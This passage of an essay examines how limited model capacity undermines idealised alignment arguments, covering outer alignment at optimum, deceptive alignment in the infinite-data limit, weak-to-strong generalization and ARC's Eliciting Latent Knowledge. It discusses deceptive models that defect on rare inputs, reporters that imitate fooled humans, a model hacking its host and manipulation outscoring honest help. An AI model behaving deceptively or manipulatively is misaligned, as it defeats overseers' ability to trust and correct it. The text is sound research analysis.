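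Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on what such a system can return. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Then

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in d dimensions. The minimum dimensions for γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, are as follows.

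| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. With embeddings that short, no network of any size could meet the requirement for 1,000 results from a billion documents. The requirement is severe, though, because it covers every possible set of documents, most of which nobody will ever search for. Weller and colleagues reply that queries with several conditions, such as "novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", increasingly bring together previously unconnected documents.

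They also tested the limit without any network, by adjusting the embeddings directly to return every pair from a small collection. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions. They treat this as a best case that no real model could beat, but the result partly reflects the optimiser. The proven limit depends on requiring each pair to score clearly higher than the other documents. If the lead can be arbitrarily small, four dimensions are enough to return every pair from a collection of any size, with the documents placed along a suitable closed curve. With 100 documents, some leads would be only a few millionths, so gradient descent may never find this arrangement and rounding could erase the leads.

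Weller and colleagues then built a dataset of very simple facts, such as who likes apples, with queries that cover many combinations of documents. The best embedding models of 2025 did badly on it. Designs that give each document several embeddings, or that read the query and document together, avoid the limit of using a single vector per document.

Language models also have a bottleneck at the last layer, which usually computes each token's score as a weighted sum of internal values. The 4.9-billion-parameter model that Videau and colleagues trained has 3,264 of these values and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its scores can therefore vary in at most 3,264 independent directions, and most patterns of 128,256 scores are impossible in any context. The one-weight policy in the DPO example had an extreme form of this restriction, since no value of θ could make response 3 the most probable.

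*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) calculates how much a similar bottleneck increases loss in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model predicts each token from the one before it, using fixed random embeddings of limited width. The paper studies the best possible fit, so poor optimisation does not contribute to the excess loss. It derives scaling laws for that excess loss in terms of width, vocabulary size and amount of data, and its experiments on two collections of English text support the predicted curves. Limited width alone can therefore make loss depend on model size in a regular way.

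## Alignment arguments that depend on model capacity

If large networks still fall short of the best possible predictor, a safety argument about that predictor may not apply to them. Some arguments have explicit assumptions about capacity. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail requires the true theory to have positive prior weight, and Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO matches RLHF requires a tabular policy class. In less formal alignment writing, the assumption is often only implied by a word such as "optimal" or "perfect".

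### Outer alignment at optimum

Alignment researchers often split the problem of training a safe AI system into two parts. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the training objective rewards the right behaviour, and *inner alignment* concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective. In 2020 Evan Hubinger proposed a test for outer alignment, which Lukas Finnveden quotes in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. A loss is *outer aligned at optimum* if every possible model that achieves the best score under it is "aligned with our goals".

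The result of this test depends on which models count as possible. In a comment thread titled *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, someone asked whether a loss should be called outer aligned only with respect to some model class. Hubinger agreed and explained that the definition used "the model class of all functions", which has unlimited capacity. Hubinger called this class "obviously too large" but said it kept the definition general.

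A loss can pass this test and still give poor results when the model is small. Logistic loss passes, but in the two-input classification problem, minimizing it over the one-weight class produced a classifier that was wrong 80% of the time.

Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) restates the definition in terms of "perfect training and infinite data". A footnote adds that the model must "always have optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". For a fixed architecture, perfect training and infinite data do not ensure optimal loss on every data point. The straight-line rain forecaster had both, but its forecasts were wrong for all three barometer readings.

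### Rare data points and average loss

John Wentworth's post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) argues that if the objective is outer aligned, only imperfect optimisation can produce a misaligned model, because a misaligned model could be optimal only if the objective were wrong.

With a fixed architecture, there is a third possibility, that the objective is right and the optimiser finds the best weights, but no weights give the optimal behaviour. Wentworth's argument can still cover this case if it is counted as a failure of the objective, where "optimal" means best in the class of functions the network can represent, or as a failure of optimisation, where it means best overall. Neither description suggests the remedy, which is to use a richer or better-suited class.

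One commenter suggested that "infinite data" should include every input from both training and deployment. Wentworth objected that how often each input appeared would still matter, because a system optimised for average performance will "trade off better performance on more-often-seen data points" against worse performance on rare ones. Hubinger replied that this was true only of reinforcement learning, because in supervised learning "perfect loss requires being correct on every data point".

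Hubinger and Wentworth are describing learners with different capacities. Hubinger's statement holds if the class of functions the learner can represent includes one that is right on every input, because that function has the lowest possible loss under any mix of inputs. If the class has no such function, Wentworth's statement holds, as with the predictor in the first section that had to give the same number to common and rare inputs.

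The distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning matters less than model capacity. In a fixed environment that it can fully observe, a tabular policy can take the best action in every situation, but a policy with shared weights may have to do worse in some situations to do better in others. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions also affect which situations arise.

Wentworth also objected that perfect loss is possible only if identical inputs always have the same label. With infinite data, identical MRI scans would come from some patients with cancer and some without, so no function of the scan could be right every time. An unrestricted learner with a strictly proper loss would still give each scan its true probability of cancer, whether the scan was common or rare, so conflicting labels alone do not force a trade-off between different scans. The learner's predictions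 would be wrong if the same scan indicated a different risk in deployment, and extra capacity would not prevent that.

Wentworth then extended the example to different scans that the learner treats alike, pointing out that "real supervised learners do not learn every possible function". This version does depend on capacity. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two kinds of scan, with cancer rates of 10% and 60%. If the first kind makes up 90% of the training data, the network's best forecast for both is 15%. At a hospital where the two kinds are equally common, 35% of patients have cancer, but the network still forecasts 15%. An unrestricted learner would forecast 10% for the first kind and 60% for the second in both settings.

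Wentworth eventually wrote that if the correct label is a fixed function of the input and that function is "in the supervised learner's space", then the usual causes of generalisation error have been assumed away. Hubinger replied that this was intentional, because the definition of outer alignment was meant to leave generalisation out. Both accepted that the idealisation removes these causes of error, but they disagreed about whether a definition should do so.

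### An ideal predictor with no room to misbehave

Finnveden uses Hubinger's definition to defend prediction-only AI systems against a worry about the *universal prior*, the weighting of programs in Solomonoff induction. Some of those programs might simulate worlds with intelligent beings, who could predict our data accurately until their program had gained enough weight and then distort later predictions for their own ends.

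Finnveden replies that such a predictor would not be optimal. A model that answered every scientific question correctly "doesn't have any wiggle room to optimise against us", because changing any answer would make it wrong. Rohin Shah agrees in the comments that the harmful programs are not a problem in the limit of infinite data, but they matter because they might take over after a finite amount.

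Finnveden's argument implicitly assumes unlimited capacity, because it assumes that the predictor is optimal on every question. A network of fixed size may give some wrong answers even with infinite data. A low loss limits how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. If the network gets 0.1% of a million questions wrong, its error rate is the same whichever 1,000 questions they are. Limited capacity does not make the errors malicious, and a network that used some of its weights for sabotage would have fewer left for prediction, but the argument no longer rules out harmful errors.

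Another commenter objected that prediction is not a well-defined optimisation problem until someone specifies a prior as well as a loss. For a finite model, the mix of questions must also be specified, because it affects which ones the model gets wrong.

Finnveden makes an exception for predictions that affect their own outcomes. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone does not select the harmless one. Extra capacity does not solve this problem and could help a model find more such forecasts.

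A related problem arises if a model can choose answers that lead to easier questions later. Finnveden proposes defining optimal performance as predicting each word correctly, not as minimising total loss over time. Finnveden expects supervised training to favour correct prediction of each word, since it penalises every wrong answer, even one that leads to easier questions. Shah is less sure, because an outer loop that tunes the training settings could reward models for making later questions easier.

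### Deceptive models in the infinite-data limit

A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training because it has inferred that it is being trained, but pursues a different goal once deployed. In the thread under Wentworth's post, Hubinger wrote that deception should never occur in the limit of infinite data, because "a deceptive model has to defect on some data point". Here "infinite data" includes everything the model will encounter in deployment.

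If the loss penalises every defection, a deceptive function is never optimal for a learner with unlimited capacity. Replacing the function's output with the right one on each input where it defects gives a function with a lower loss, which the learner can also represent.

A restricted class may not contain the corrected function. Suppose a deceptive model defects on a share q of inputs, and each defection adds c to its loss. Suppose also that the best honest model in the class is less accurate on other inputs, which raises its average loss by a. Perfect training then selects the deceptive model whenever

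a > q · c

If the model defects on one input in a million and each defection adds 10 nats to the loss, the right-hand side is 0.00001 nats. Under the scaling laws that Videau and colleagues fitted, the capacity term for a trillion-parameter model is at least 0.04 nats, or 4,000 times as large. A tiny difference in ordinary accuracy could therefore outweigh the penalty for rare defections, though this is not evidence that deceptive models predict better than honest ones.

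The argument requires only that the model class contain, for each deceptive model, an honest one that is at least as good, which is a weaker condition than unlimited capacity. Calibration similarly requires only that the class contain certain adjustments of its members. An honest model might need less capacity than a deceptive one, since it would not have to detect whether it was in training. But if the deceptive model behaves well by working out what its trainers want, an honest replacement needs another way to produce the same behaviour.

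Two objections in the thread apply to models of any capacity. Wentworth noted that if "infinite data" means only training data, a defection could be rare in training but common in deployment. Another commenter described a model that gives the right output for every input while its computation hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger answered by counting such effects as part of the output. That fixes the definition, but a training loss computed only from the ordinary output would still not penalise them.

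### Students that benefit from limited capacity

The arguments so far need a learner with enough capacity to be right everywhere. *Weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model, can instead depend on the learner's capacity being limited. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a model at the level of GPT-4 outperformed its GPT-2-level supervisor but did not fully match what it could achieve with true labels.

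*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains how this can happen under squared loss. Let t be the true function, w the supervisor's labels and s the student's function. The student picks s from its class H to fit w as closely as possible. The *misfit* is the remaining disagreement, E[(s − w)²], where E is the average over inputs.

The theorem assumes that H contains t and is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in H is also in H. It states that

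E[(s − t)²] ≤ E[(w − t)²] − E[(s − w)²]

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit.

To prove it, take any λ between 0 and 1. Convexity puts s + λ(t − s) in H, and this function cannot fit the supervisor's labels better than s does:

E[(s + λ(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the left-hand side, cancelling and dividing by λ gives

2E[(s − w)(t − s)] + λE[(t − s)²] ≥ 0

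As λ shrinks to zero, the second term disappears, so E[(s − w)(t − s)] cannot be negative. The supervisor's error is

E[(w − t)²] = E[(s − t)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(s − w)(t − s)]

and dropping the last term gives the theorem.

In the rain forecaster example, suppose the true chances of rain are 90%, 60% and 30%, which a straight line can match, and two supervisors each train a straight-line student.

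| Barometer reading | Truth | Supervisor A | Student of A | Supervisor B | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The student of A cannot reproduce A's single large mistake. Its misfit is 0.02, which is exactly how much it improves on A. A student with unlimited capacity would copy A's labels, have a misfit of zero and keep the full error of 0.03. (It would copy only consistent mistakes. If A's labels for the same reading were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a student with enough data would learn their average.)

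B is more accurate than A but trains the worse student, because a straight line can express B's mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students of this kind, whose functions are weighted sums of fixed features:

gain = the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student cannot express − the student's own approximation error

The second term is zero in the table because the true frequencies lie on a straight line. With the original frequencies of 90%, 30% and 30%, the term is 0.02, so even a perfect supervisor would train a student worse than itself. The ideal student class is therefore large enough to contain the truth but small enough to exclude the supervisor's mistakes.

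Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data is not always enough to identify a good supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same labels from the supervisors. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some true labels.

Real networks only partly satisfy the assumptions that Charikar and colleagues state. Convexity holds if engineers train only a linear last layer, but generally fails if they train the whole network. If the best function in H has a squared error of ε, the guarantee includes an extra error term of order √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which could easily exceed the guaranteed improvement.

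The experiments used three datasets of molecular properties, with a 12-layer student and 2-layer supervisors. The student's gain roughly matched the misfit. On the Lipop dataset, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight supervisors, so the theorem's exact form did not hold. However, the supervisor with the lowest error minus misfit still produced the best student.

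*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by allowing weighted averages of k student models, though this adds an error term that goes to zero as k grows.

A student can avoid copying its supervisor even when its model class is large enough to do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes students that could imitate the weak labels perfectly but still learn the true task, even when those labels are close to random guessing. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the teacher and student the same class of linear functions and the same training rule. In the simplest case, the student outperforms the teacher when the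 number of teacher-labelled examples lies in an intermediate range, because it learns too little from fewer examples and picks up the teacher's noise from more. They cite a large study of language models in which adding teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

Stopping training early can have the same effect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a teacher whose only source of error is its limited capacity. The student learns the teacher's useful components first, and training stops before it learns the rest. The student's error can then scale as the square of the teacher's, although some settings bring no improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long.

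Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that a regularised student can learn at the best possible rate even from a teacher that does not improve with more data. In all these cases, a limit on data or training, or a penalty on the weights, keeps the student from reproducing its supervisor, as a small class does in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. With unlimited labels, perfect training and no penalty, a student that can represent its supervisor reproduces it.

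*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that much of the theory of weak-to-strong generalization relies on abstract conditions and does not guarantee that it occurs under ordinary gradient-based training. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on true labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

### Simplicity and honest answers

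A student that learns to copy human mistakes is also the central worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The system's designers train a *reporter* on cases where people know the answer, so that it can answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

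Two reporters would fit those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the system's internal model represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person looking at the camera footage would say. Their answers differ if a thief has tampered with the cameras, because the person would then be wrong.

When people's training answers are all correct, the translator, which reports what the model knows, and the human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, have the same loss. A learner that can represent any function could therefore learn either one. If some answers are wrong because the footage fooled people, the human simulator has the lower loss. Designers therefore need some other reason for training to select the translator, such as a limit on the reporter's complexity.

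Such a limit helps only if the translator is simpler than the human simulator. Suppose the translator takes 1 million bits to describe and the simulator takes 10 million. A cap of 5 million bits then excludes the simulator. But according to the report, translation could become more complex as the AI system's internal model grows, while people stay the same. If the translator needed 20 million bits, any cap that allowed it would also allow the simulator, and a preference for simplicity would favour the simulator.

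ARC has since described an approach that involves "never trusting the input-output behavior of the full model" or of its components. The aim is to break a model into pieces that cannot conspire. As an example of how not to do this, ARC describes analysing a network one neuron at a time on the grounds that a single neuron cannot be deceptive. Each neuron has very little capacity, but together the neurons may have enough to deceive.

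### Rejecting schemes that fail at the optimum

Idealised arguments can still help rule out alignment schemes. Finnveden defends them as a way to divide the work into two steps. Researchers first look for a design that would be safe if training always gave optimal performance, then for a training procedure that comes close enough to that. They can reject a scheme that fails the first step before working on the second. Hubinger gives the example of training a model to maximise paperclips, which is not an aligned objective even with infinite data.

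The argument that a training scheme is unsafe because its optimum is harmful applies to a finite model only if the model can reach that optimum. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and honest help scores 0.90 on average while skilful manipulation scores 0.95. A small model that cannot manipulate anyone may still learn to help, because helping is the best policy it can learn. If a larger model can learn the manipulative policy, perfect training selects it. This is a good reason to reject a scheme meant to keep working as models improve, but the idealised argument alone does not show that the scheme is unsafe for the small model.

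A loss fails Hubinger's test if even one optimal function is misaligned. In the diamond example with correct human answers, the loss fails because the simulator is optimal, but the translator is also optimal, and training might find it instead. The case for rejecting a loss is much stronger when every function with a near-optimal loss is harmful, as in the paperclip example.

Passing the test guarantees that a finite model is aligned only if there is a margin, meaning that every function whose loss is within δ of the optimum is aligned. Any model that gets within δ is then aligned, whatever its architecture. For harms that occur on one input in a million, δ may have to be around 0.00001 nats, as in the deception example. Developers could not confirm that a language model was that close to the optimum, because scaling laws fitted to the same runs can give estimates of the unavoidable loss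 that differ by more than half a nat.

Alex Turner objects to this way of reasoning more generally in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner argues that people who think of reward only as an encoding of what they want "lose track of important learning dynamics", and prefers to think of the loss as a chisel that shapes the model. Limited capacity supports part of this objection, because the best function in a class depends on the class as well as the loss. The rest of the objection concerns which functions training reaches, and would apply to a network of any size.

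| Argument | Assumption about capacity | What remains for a finite model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment at optimum | Unlimited, stated openly | No guarantee without a margin around the optimum |
| Perfect supervised loss means being right on every input | Unlimited or realizable, accepted openly during the debate | True if the class contains a function that is right everywhere |
| An optimal predictor has no room to misbehave | Unlimited, assumed silently | A limit on the number of errors, not on their pattern |
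| Deception cannot survive infinite data | Unlimited, assumed silently | True if the class contains an honest model at least as good as each deceptive one |
| A student gains at least its misfit | A convex class containing the truth, stated openly | A gain only if something stops the student from copying its supervisor |
| Simplicity favours honest reporters | Limited or penalised complexity | Helpful only if the honest reporter is simpler |
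| Schemes that fail at the optimum can be rejected | Enough capacity to reach the harmful optimum, usually left unstated | Reasonable for schemes meant to scale, weaker for a fixed small model |
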